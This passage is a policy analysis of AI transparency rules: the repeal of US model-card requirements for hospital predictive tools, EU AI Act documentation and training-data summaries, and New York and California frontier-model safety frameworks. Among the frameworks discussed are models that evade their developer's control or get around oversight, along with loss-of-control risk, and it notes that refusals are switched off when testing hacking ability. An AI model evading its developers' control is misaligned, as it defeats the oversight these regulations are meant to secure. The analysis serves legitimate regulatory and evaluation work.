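A developer's own performance figures can be far off. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong, Otles and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model came from Epic, the largest US maker of hospital record systems. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold they tested, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients.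 A model card with only the developer's internal results would have misled a hospital about this model, even if every figure on it was accurate.

The card could be blank for other companies' tools. Suppose a hospital has a certified record system from company A. If A builds a sepsis alert, or licenses one from company B and supplies it as part of its own product, A has to complete the card. If the hospital buys the alert directly from B and connects it to the system, A only has to provide fields where the hospital's staff can record the attributes, and B has no duty to supply the information.

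ONC had proposed requiring the software to show when another company's attributes were missing. *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*, a Healthcare IT News article about a later rule, notes that ONC dropped that requirement from the final rule. A nurse who found an empty card could not tell whether the information did not exist, the vendor had withheld it, or nobody at the hospital had entered it.

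### The duty to manage risks

HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied. For each tool, they had to analyze risks to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. They had to take steps to reduce those risks and set policies for how they acquired, managed and used data. From January 2025, they had to keep reviewing these practices and the source attributes, and update them as necessary.

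The public could see only a summary of the risk practices. The cards were inside the software, and each hospital chose which staff could open them. Researchers and journalists therefore had no easy way to collect and compare the cards, as others have done with public model cards on sites like Hugging Face.

### From HTI-1 to HTI-5

ONC proposed the source attributes in April 2023 and published the final rule, HTI-1, on January 9, 2024. The rule's text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), gives an effective date of February 8, but ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* page gives March 11. Developers had until the end of 2024 to update their products.

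In HTI-1, ONC described the decision-support requirements as "especially aligned" with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, less than three weeks after the requirements began to apply. Three days later, he ordered agencies to review actions taken under it and to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with his policy of promoting American AI dominance. ONC later acknowledged that it had proposed the attributes six months before Biden issued his order, but it still treated them as covered by the review because their aims were similar to those of Biden's order.

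ONC published *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the HTI-5 proposal, on December 29, 2025. It would remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, including the decision-support criterion that contained the model card. ONC accepted comments until February 27, 2026, as notice and comment requires.

ONC then released the final rule on October 26 and published it on October 28. The agency "significantly scaled back its approach", according to Landi (2026) in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, and removed 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34. But it still removed the model card requirements. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists the deletions: the source attributes, the duty to display them, the risk-management duty and the duty to keep both up to date.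 According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review by Congress's audit office, the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, apart from a few amendments that follow on January 1. By then, developers will have been subject to the full requirements for just under two years.

### The agency's reasons

ONC justified the repeal partly by saying that nobody used the cards. According to its proposal, developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to engage with source attributes while caring for patients. ONC wrote that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed these attributes. It also knew of no evidence that the cards had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients. ONC concluded that it had been "incorrect" to assume the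 information would help organizations decide whether to use a tool.

ONC also cited the cost to developers, who had told the agency that the requirements were burdensome and slowed innovation. Part of the complaint concerned a separate requirement that certified software support predictive tools using any item in a national list of standard health data, including phone numbers, which few medical models need. ONC separately proposed to shorten that list. It could have done so and kept the model cards, so complaints about the list do not support removing the cards.

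The unequal treatment of companies was a stronger objection. The EHR Association, a trade group for electronic health record makers, called it "simply unacceptable" to impose strict requirements on certified software but not on other technology companies doing similar work. ONC accepted that its legal powers did not allow it to treat similar tools alike. It couldn't extend the rule to uncertified companies, so it could end the inequality only by removing the requirement for everyone. The inequality also weakened the rule's benefits, because a hospital choosing between a certified company's alert and an uncertified startup's might have a full model card for only one of them.

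In the final rule, ONC also took the position that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog essay on the repeal. But many decision-support tools in record systems fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use inputs such as race, sex or age. HTI-1's card required developers to disclose the use of such data. Without the card, hospitals must still make those efforts but no longer have a guaranteed source for the information.

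### Who the readers were

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the commenters who addressed the model card opposed its removal. Some argued that ONC had focused on the wrong readers. Doctors were unlikely to study a model's training data during a shift, they said, but a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams could do so before anyone used the tool, and could later use the card to compare its performance with what the developer had promised. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement.

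The commenters' account fits how hospitals get these tools. In *Health Affairs*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that 65 percent used predictive models. Of those, 79 percent used models from the company that supplied their record system. These hospitals already have the software when they consider turning on a model, so their staff could read the card before deciding. Some hospitals have staff who evaluate models. Of the hospitals using predictive models, 61 percent had checked accuracy on their own patients, and 44 percent had checked for bias.

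The survey predates the cards, so it cannot show that anyone used them, but it does show that many hospitals had potential readers. Nearly four in ten hospitals with predictive models had not checked accuracy locally. These hospitals probably depended on whatever the developer told them, which suggests they needed the cards most.

ONC's evidence about how the cards were used is also weak. The agency cited an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association to support its claim that clinicians rarely had time for the cards. The association represents the companies that had to pay for the cards, and its members had by then been subject to the requirement for three and a half months. Software developers are not well placed to know what a hospital committee reads before approving a tool, though they may well be right about clinicians, and even the commenters who opposed the repeal largely agreed with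 them on that.

Given the rule's design, the lack of public evidence is also unsurprising. HTI-1 did not require anyone to count how often staff opened a card or to report decisions that changed because of one. The cards were behind hospital logins, and committees rarely publish their minutes. If a safety team had rejected a sepsis alert in June 2025 because its card showed no outside test, ONC would probably never have known.

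A Medicare pilot program called WISeR shows how records make a program easier to judge. WISeR uses AI systems to help decide whether Medicare will cover certain treatments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the program through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and that the approval rate rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. ONC had no comparable numbers for model cards, so neither the agency nor the commenters could show whether the cards had worked.

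The evidence on completeness has the same gap. Outsiders could not readily collect the cards, so they could not count how many developers wrote "not available" or gave answers like those in the right-hand column of the sepsis table. A public registry would have made that count easy. It would also have let a hospital learn from the card of another hospital's vendor, and let a buyer see a card before signing a contract.

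HTI-1 only partly achieved meaningful disclosure. It required specific headings, but the answers under them could be vague. Developers chose their own measures, which made comparison difficult, and they could leave out the items that would have helped a hospital check their answers. It is unknown whether anyone used the cards. ONC could have addressed the first three weaknesses by amending the rule and investigated the fourth by surveying hospital committees.

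### How much of the savings comes from the model cards

The Department of Health and Human Services estimates that HTI-5 as a whole, including the other criteria that ONC removed or revised, will save $1.55 billion. This is a present value, the sum today that is equivalent to savings that begin in 2027 and never end, discounted by 7 percent a year. Pennic gives the annual equivalent as $108.1 million.

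The model cards account for an unknown part of that $108.1 million. ONC counted 707 active certifications in June 2025, so if all the savings came from the cards, the average would be about $153,000 a year for each certified product. The true average must be lower because the rule also cuts testing and reporting duties unrelated to AI, though companies with many predictive tools would save more than the average.

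ONC's estimate of the savings hardly changed between the two versions of the rule, from $1.53 billion when it planned to remove 34 criteria to $1.55 billion when it removed 14. Either removing the other 20 would have saved little, or ONC changed its other assumptions. If removing them would have saved little, most of the savings come from the changes that ONC kept, and the repeal of the model card is one of several possible sources.

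When ONC issued HTI-1, it predicted that better information would lead hospitals to choose more accurate tools, and that for sepsis alone this could save up to $3 billion over ten years. That is up to $300 million a year, nearly three times the annual savings from all of HTI-5. If removing the model cards accounts for half of the HTI-5 savings, or about $54 million a year, then a fifth of the top sepsis estimate would have been enough to justify keeping them.

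The case for repeal therefore depends on the benefits being close to zero. In the proposal, ONC wrote that it understood the predicted benefits "are not being realized", citing the lack of published research. It expected the repeal to impose no costs, in effect valuing the lost information at zero. ONC's original estimate of $3 billion in benefits was speculative, since the agency assumed that hospitals would read the cards and switch to better tools. But it replaced that untested assumption with another after a year, which is little time for a hospital to change a sepsis tool and for researchers to measure and publish the result.

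### What remains for hospitals

Developers can still keep their cards after the repeal. For several other criteria, ONC argued that companies would not remove features that they had already built and that their customers wanted. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final text of HTI-5, similarly appeals to the market, predicting that developers will have more time for health care providers' technological needs. The screens for source attributes may well survive for the same reason, but their contents are less likely to stay current because nobody now has to revise a card when the model changes.

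The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule in general terms and did not mention model cards. Hospitals can still ask developers for a model card. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again with each model update. A contract could improve on HTI-1 by requiring an outside test or specifying how the developer must measure performance, and it could cover startups that never sought certification.

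Large hospital systems have the lawyers and purchasing power to negotiate such terms. Small rural hospitals usually have neither, but under HTI-1 they got the same card as everyone else. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins and those belonging to larger systems were more likely to test models on their own patients. The hospitals least able to negotiate for a card are therefore often the ones that need it most, because they are less likely to do their own testing.

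## Europe's documentation forms for general-purpose models

Under the AI Act, a European company that builds a product on another developer's model has a right to some documentation, whereas an American hospital must now negotiate for it. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the developer must provide enough for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The article also requires developers to document their models for regulators and to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content.

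Those phrases could cover almost any level of detail. For the first two documents, the experts who drafted the code of practice turned the lists in the Act's annexes into a form. The Act has no annex for the public summary, so the Commission designed the summary's form from scratch.

### Two annexes for two kinds of reader

Both annexes begin with the same description of the model and differ after that. The description covers the model's intended tasks, the kinds of product it can go into, its use policies, release date, distribution, architecture, number of parameters, inputs, outputs and license.

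*Annex XI* lists what regulators can request, including the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the computing power, training time and energy used. The list also includes how the developer obtained and selected its data, how many data points it used, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and biases.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the information that companies building on the model receive. It omits most of those items and adds practical ones, such as compatible software versions and the maximum size of inputs. A bank building a mortgage assistant, for example, needs to know whether the model can take in a whole application file at once, but it can manage without the energy figure. The bank also learns the type and provenance of the training data and how the developer cleaned and filtered it.

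Neither annex lists test results for ordinary models. Article 53 includes "the results of its evaluation" in the documentation for regulators, but Annex XI puts those results in a second section that applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers of those models must also describe their adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and explain how the software components fit together.

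Annex XII has no item for test results, even though the article requires developers to give companies an understanding of the model's limitations. A developer that covered only the listed items would tell the bank how to connect the model but not how often it makes mistakes. The US health rule had the opposite emphasis. Both annexes set minimums, so the bank could argue that the article entitles it to more, but it could not point to a listed item for support.

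### From a list to a form

The code's drafters had to settle many questions such as whether a developer could answer "over a trillion" for "number of parameters." They published a first draft in November 2024 and the final text in July 2025, according to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*.

The form first appeared in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), released that March, which also called for developers to keep their documentation for ten years. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, Oliver and Bommasani (2025), the experts who led the drafting, present the final form as an easy way to compile the information that both annexes require.

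The *Model Documentation Form* has fields on the model's identity, properties, distribution, use, training process, data, computing and energy. Three columns of checkboxes show whether each answer goes to the AI Office, the national authorities that supervise AI products, or the companies building on the model. Some fields appear twice, with a precise version for one recipient and a rougher version for another.

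| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Maximum input and output size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hardware, software and tools needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |
| Reasons for the main training choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Provenance of the data, in six categories | Yes | Yes | Yes |
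| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of data points | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training time | Days elapsed, and days of use for each type of chip | One of four ranges | No |
| Computing used for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | No |

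The numerical fields are much more specific than the annexes. The written answers are less tightly controlled, though the form recommends lengths for them, from 20 words on architecture to 400 on the training process. A developer that used the full recommended length everywhere would write about 3,000 words, a small fraction of a 200-page system card. Someone could read several of these forms in an afternoon and compare them field by field. But the 200 words recommended for describing how a developer looked for biases in its training data leave little room for the findings, which the form does not require.

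Like the annexes it follows, the form has no field for test scores, error rates or known failures, so it falls short of a full model card. The code covers evaluation results in its safety chapter, which applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

The drafters also limited what companies building on a model may learn about its size. Annex XII lists the "number of parameters" without qualification, but the form gives these companies only a range, and the top range starts at one trillion. The drafters had some legal support for this, because Article 53 protects trade secrets in the information these companies receive, but a court could still read "number" more literally. The range is probably enough for the bank, because its engineers care about the model's speed, price and accuracy, and the parameter count is only a rough guide to these.

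### One training run, seen by each recipient

If a developer trains a model with 2.4 × 10^25 operations, the example used in the form, the AI Office can obtain that figure, but a national authority can obtain only the order of magnitude, 10^25. The bank receives no figure. The public doesn't receive one either, because the training-data summary has no field for the amount of computation.

The rougher figure is enough for national authorities, which mainly need the form to check high-risk products built on someone else's model and rarely need to know exactly how much computing went into that model. The AI Office supervises the models themselves and needs the precise figure, because a developer near the Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, has a reason to undercount.

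The AI Office can partly check the reported number of training operations against the training time. The form's sample answer for training time is 4 × 10^5 days of use on Nvidia A100 chips and 2 × 10^5 days on the faster H100. At their advertised top speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the chips could perform about 2.8 × 10^25 operations in that time. Large training runs commonly reach a third to a half of top speed, which gives roughly 0.9 to 1.4 × 10^25. If a developer reported those chip-days together with 2.4 × 10^25 operations, the AI Office would have good reason to question one of the numbers.

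The same check is too imprecise to settle close cases. Reports of 9.5 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 operations would both be plausible for those chips, but only the second is above the threshold. The AI Office would then have to examine how the developer counted operations, which the developer describes in a separate field. Developers choose their own counting method until the Commission prescribes a single one by delegated act, so even figures with two significant digits may not be fully comparable.

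A developer that rents its chips may enter "N/A" for energy use if it cannot estimate the figure because its cloud provider has withheld critical information. It should then disclose what kind of information it lacks, so the AI Office knows what to look for.

Developers must give the bank its part of the form without waiting for a request, but regulators have to ask for theirs. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and ask only for the items strictly necessary for its task. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. The most precise answers may therefore stay in the developer's files until a regulator has reason to ask for them.

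### The public summary of training data

The third document is public. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning. It excludes material that a finished model only looks up while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on it. The exemption for open-source models does not apply to the summary.

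The first part of the template identifies the developer and the model, then describes the data by type, language and size. The size ranges are very broad. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a language model processes), so two developers could tick the same box even if one had used ten thousand times as much text as the other. The AI Office can obtain the amount of data to two significant figures through the documentation form.

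The second part divides the data by source, with a different level of detail for each.

| Source | What the developer publishes | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for large datasets; a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has licenses, and for which types of content | The licensors and the terms |
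| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones that are publicly known; a general description of the rest | Names that are not publicly known |
| Scraped websites | Crawlers, their purpose and behavior, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10 percent of domains | The other 90 percent of domains, and all individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which of its services | The amount |
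| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models that generated it, if on the market; a description of other models | The amount |

A seventh category covers everything else, such as digitized books and examples written by paid workers. In the last part of the template, the developer must describe how it respected opt-outs under EU copyright law, which lets rights holders refuse some automated copying of their works. It must also describe in general terms how it removed illegal content.

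A public dataset is "large" if it exceeds 3 percent of all the public data of the same type that the developer used. A developer with 5 trillion tokens of public text would have to name every dataset above 150 billion tokens. Developers may not split a dataset to stay under the limit.

For scraped websites, the developer ranks the domains by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10 percent. A developer that scraped 2 million domains would list 200,000. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so a startup that scraped 50,000 domains would list 1,000.

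A national newspaper would probably find its domain on such a list, but a photographer with a small website probably wouldn't, even if the developer had copied every picture. The list also shows domains only at the level of "example.com", so a writer who publishes on a large blogging platform would see the platform's name without learning whether the developer had used her blog. The Commission recommends that developers answer rights holders who ask about unlisted domains, but this is voluntary.

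The level of detail also depends on how the developer got the pages. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, offers free snapshots of much of the web. A developer that trains on one of them reports it as a public dataset, with a name, a link and, if it used only part of the snapshot, its general approach to selecting that part. It does not have to list any domains, as it would if it had scraped the same pages itself. A rights holder can search the snapshot for her site, which is more than the domain list would let her do, but she still can't tell whether the developer filtered out her pages.

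Data provenance is therefore disclosed differently from computing. In the documentation form, the bank gets checkboxes such as "web crawling" and "user data", while regulators can also get an account of how the developer selected its data and obtained the rights to it. Neither version of the form has a field for website names, so anyone who wants them, including a regulator, has to start with the public summary.

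### What rights holders and developers wanted

The AI Office consulted the public between July and September 2024 and received more than 430 responses. It then drew up a preliminary approach, and the final template takes into account comments from 111 stakeholders, including developers, business associations, rights holders' organizations, academics and public authorities. The Commission does not explain which comments changed which fields, but its reasons for the final text show where the two main groups' interests conflicted.

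Rights holders needed enough information to enforce their rights. For an individual author, that means finding out whether a developer used a particular book. Developers wanted to protect their trade secrets, especially which data they chose and in what proportions. Both groups could cite the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles. One recital describes the summary as a way to help copyright holders enforce their rights, but also as "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed. The AI Office (2025) repeated both aims when it presented its plans in January 2025.

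The Commission decided against listing individual works because it said this would go beyond a "summary". Rights holders got the domain list, the names of large public datasets and information about crawlers and opt-outs. Developers did not have to disclose the exact mix of sources or the names of their licensing partners. The Commission said it asked for less detail about licensed data because the rights holders concerned are parties to the agreements. However, other publishers negotiating their own deals might want to know who else has one.

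The domain list is the part of the compromise that developers can most easily challenge. The recital describes a summary in "narrative form", and the Commission calls the list a "summarised narrative" while allowing developers to supply it as a downloadable file. A file of 200,000 domain names is not a narrative in any ordinary sense. Without the list, however, a rights holder would have only general descriptions such as "news sites and forums", which fit nearly every large language model.

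The trade secret argument is also weaker for domain names than for the proportions of the training data mix, because a website's owner can often see a crawler's visits in the server logs. The domain list also shows whether the developer trained on the copied pages, which the logs don't.

The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, also found the code's transparency chapter incomplete. It argued that many of the most important details for judging an AI system concern data practices. In the documentation form, this criticism applies mainly to the information given to companies that build on a model. The bank could not tell from its six checkboxes, for example, that most of the training text about mortgages came from American websites.

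### Which texts are binding

The annexes are part of the Act and bind every developer within their scope. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the template is also mandatory, unlike the code of practice.

Developers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance only until the European standards bodies publish a harmonized standard for these duties. A developer that followed such a standard would be in a stronger position, because it would be legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. A developer could fill in the same documentation form without signing the code, but it would have to persuade the Commission that its approach was sufficient.

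The voluntary form is therefore more exact than the required public summary. A developer that hasn't signed the code could document its computing in a different format, and the AI Office would have to decide whether that format satisfied Annex XI. The developer could not choose a different format for the public summary, which has fixed fields but wide size ranges.

### What changed in August 2026

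The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the Commission can now request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. The AI Office still prefers to start with technical discussions and to use these powers when those are not enough.

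It also opened a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models to report suspected violations by the models' developers, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes. A bank that never received its part of the documentation can now report this. These companies are well placed to notice missing or useless answers because they use the answers to build their own products.

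Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. He found the office's approach very cooperative before August. He thinks the requests show that the office now expects developers to have their documentation drafted.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission contacted developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions. Such requests come before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), and the Commission did not name the recipients.

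Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to publish the summary of their training data. They may leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, but they must identify and justify each one. Allowing gaps is reasonable for companies that kept poor records before anyone required them. By the deadline, though, developers will have replaced many of these models, so rights holders will learn about the training data only after those models are gone.

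The later deadline may also delay information about newer models. Suppose a developer released a model in June 2025 and a version with additional training that October. Under the Commission's notice, the October version's summary can apparently cover only the additional data and refer to the original model for the rest. The original model's summary, which would cover most of the training text, isn't due until August 2027.

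The digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, did not change these duties. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to AKOS (2026), Slovenia's communications regulator. None of the eight main changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, alters the documentation that Article 53 requires. The omnibus postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, and it let somewhat larger companies use simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems. It also gave the AI Office more power over products that developers build on their own models.

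The Commission's page for Article 53 marks the omnibus's changes and shows none in that article. Annex XII, the list for companies that build on models, still has its 2024 wording on the Commission's site, so no delegated act has rewritten it. The Article 53 page lists guidelines as further material but no delegated act on measuring computing or energy.

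## Making a safety framework specific enough to check

Almost every field in Europe's documentation form records something a developer has already done, such as how many chips it used and for how many days. A safety framework is mostly about future conduct, so an agency cannot specify its contents just by listing facts for the developer to look up.

A developer might promise, "We will not release a model that could enable a major cyberattack until adequate safeguards are in place." Nobody can call this true or false on the day the developer publishes it. The promise only matters once a model comes close to that level of ability, and by then a reader needs to know what the developer meant by "could enable", "major" and "adequate". The figures on a sepsis alert's card are easier to check, because a hospital's records show how many patients developed sepsis.

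The risks themselves are also uncertain. California and New York call a risk catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and involves a frontier model contributing substantially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds are exact, but no developer can measure the harm in advance. If a test shows that a model can break into a simulated company network, the developer still has to estimate how many criminals could get hold of the model, whether they could have done the same damage without it, and how quickly defenders would respond. Two competent teams could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the risk is material. An agency can require developers to explain their reasoning, but it would struggle to prescribe what they should conclude.

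Developers also need some freedom to change their safeguards. A framework written in January may have to cover a model released in September with abilities nobody expected, and a rigid commitment could require the wrong safeguard.

### What the three regimes require

California and New York require frameworks to cover the same ten topics, which their laws list in almost the same words. The safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice also covers most of them, and applies to developers of models with systemic risk who choose to sign. The table leaves out two topics from the state laws: how the developer uses national and international standards, and how it identifies and responds to safety incidents.

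| Topic | California and New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | How the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses, which may have several tiers | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, including one the model has not reached; reasons for the tiers; estimates of when a future model will reach the next one |
| Assessments | How the developer reviews them when deciding on release or extensive internal use | Evaluations throughout the model's life, with the points that trigger extra ones |
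| Mitigations | How the developer applies them in response to the assessments | The safeguards that each tier would require |
| Outside evaluation | How the developer uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find anyone qualified |
| Security of model weights | Practices that protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering | A goal naming the kinds of attacker the developer must withstand, and measures to meet it |
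| Internal use | How the developer manages the risks, including a model that gets around oversight | Part of the assessment over the model's whole life |
| Governance | Internal practices that ensure the developer follows the framework | Who is responsible for overseeing, managing and checking each risk |
| Revision | Yearly review; publication of material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | Yearly review; a log of how and why the framework changed |

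The model weights in the fifth row are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Each regime also limits which risks count. The EU code names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The state laws cover models that give expert-level help with the same weapons or evade the control of their developer or user. They also cover cyberattacks and certain serious crimes, but only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

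That condition leaves a gap. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write the code for an attack that shuts down a hospital chain, and gang members direct each step. The damage could exceed $1 billion, but the attack would probably fall outside the states' definition because people supervised it. A developer could therefore comply with both state laws without setting a threshold for models that help human hackers. The EU code covers that kind of help.

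Thresholds best show the difference between California's word "approaches" (AGORA copy of SB 53) and New York's "in detail" (amended act, New York State Senate). The sentence "We set thresholds in consultation with internal and external experts" arguably describes an approach. A New York official could object that it lacks detail because it doesn't identify the experts, the evidence they consider or how they decide.

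Neither state expressly requires developers to publish their thresholds, so one could explain its method at length without stating the level of model ability that would make the developer act. New York's phrase "in detail" makes that omission harder to defend, but no court or agency has yet had to decide the question.

The EU code's general standard is lower than New York's, since a framework needs only a "high-level description" of the developer's processes and measures. But the code also lists particular items, such as measurable tiers and the safeguards for each one, and on those items it requires more than either state. An agency that wants specific frameworks should probably focus on the list of items, because a regulator and a company's lawyers can interpret "in detail" very differently.

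Under the states' revision topic, a developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. One developer might report on any update that raises a dangerous-capability score by five points, while another might report only on updates it sells under a new name. The second developer could improve a model for months without publishing a new report. An agency could prevent this by setting one definition of a substantial change, which is a plausible subject for a rule in New York.

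### What New York's new office has done

DIGIT had very little time to prepare for the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on September 21, 2026, according to *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), a report by the local radio station WRFA. Department of Financial Services staff with experience in cybersecurity and technology regulation were already working on the law, and Hochul promised more hires in the following weeks and months.

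DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large frontier developers must register by January 1. They register by filing the disclosure statement, and they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without it.

In the statement, a privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer lists only owners of at least 50 percent, so many public companies will have no one to list. Developers must renew the statement early if the model changes hands or the information materially changes. DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. DIGIT will also publish a list of the developers that have filed.

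None of this shows how a developer decides that a model is dangerous. The act requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could try to add a field to the form for each developer's cyber threshold. A developer might object that the items listed in the act concern identity and ownership, and that a form is the wrong place for a substantive new duty. A formal rule under DIGIT's general rulemaking power would be easier to defend in court.

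No DIGIT rule yet specifies what a safety framework must contain. The office's known steps by mid-November concerned registration and safety incident reporting, and neither the governor's September announcement nor the coverage of the portal mentions a proposed, emergency or final rule on frameworks. On January 1, large developers will therefore have to work from the statute, which lists ten topics and requires frameworks to address them "in detail".

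DIGIT can no longer finalize an ordinary rule by that date. New York's administrative procedure act generally gives the public at least 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, so a proposal published in early December could not become final before February. DIGIT could adopt an emergency rule that takes effect immediately, but the rule would lapse after 90 days unless the office renewed it. DIGIT would also have to explain the emergency, which would be awkward because the legislature set the deadline in March.

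Waiting has some advantages. By the spring DIGIT will have frameworks that developers wrote for the same ten topics, and can see where they are vague before deciding what to require. It will also have received its first summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. Large developers have to send these every three months unless DIGIT agrees to another reasonable schedule. In California, the developer specifies the schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to consider negotiating less frequent summaries in New York, and DIGIT could agree to that in exchange for better ones.

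The state may also soon have more technical help. According to Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*, a new center at Binghamton University will bring together more than 80 researchers to test advanced AI systems and evaluate safety frameworks. The researchers could help DIGIT work out which facts a framework must include for outsiders to test its claims.

Some politicians already want to require more than documents. Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A proposed second RAISE Act would give regulators more power to scrutinize how companies develop models, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, and potentially limit AI companies' computing resources (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would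 expand AI oversight*). Such a law would make the lack of detail in frameworks a more pressing problem, because auditors would need something specific to check.

### One cyber threshold written three ways

Suppose an agency such as DIGIT wants every framework to include a threshold for dangerous hacking ability.

An agency could accept a general promise such as "We evaluate our models for dangerous cyber capabilities and apply appropriate safeguards before release." Any developer could make this promise, including one that spends only an afternoon on its evaluation.

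The agency could instead require certain facts and let each developer supply its own answers. The answers below are invented.

| Required fact | A developer's answer |
|---|---|
| The ability that crosses the threshold | Taking full control of a company network without human help |
| The test | A simulated network of 60 computers with up-to-date software and active defenders |
| The conditions | Refusals switched off, common hacking tools available, up to $5,000 of computing for each attempt |
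| The result that counts | At least 3 successes in 10 attempts |
| When the developer tests | Before release, before more than 50 employees can use the model, and after any major further training |
| What happens next | No outside access until an independent team has spent 200 hours trying to get past the safeguards and failed |
| Who decides | The chief security officer, with a review by the board within a week |
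| What would change the threshold | Evidence that a model below it had contributed to a serious attack |

The agency could instead write a fixed test into its rule. Every developer would run the same 100 hacking exercises, and a model would pass if it completed fewer than 60. A developer could release a model that failed only with the safeguards listed in the rule.

| | General promise | Required facts | Fixed test |
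|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparable | No | Partly; the headings match but the tests differ | Yes, if every developer runs it under the same conditions |
| Checkable | No | Yes, for someone with access to the model or the test records | Yes, for someone with access to the model |
| Usable by someone who can act | Hardly | Yes, by regulators and evaluators with technical skill | Yes, even by an official with little technical skill |
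| Time before it goes out of date | It never does, because it contains so little | Years for the headings; perhaps a year for a developer's answers | Possibly less than a year |

The conditions of the test matter as much as the result. A model that refuses to hack anything will score zero on a hacking test unless the developer turns off its refusals. That score shows that the refusals work, but not what a thief could do with the weights. The same model could also look much weaker with a spending limit of $50 per attempt than with a limit of $5,000.

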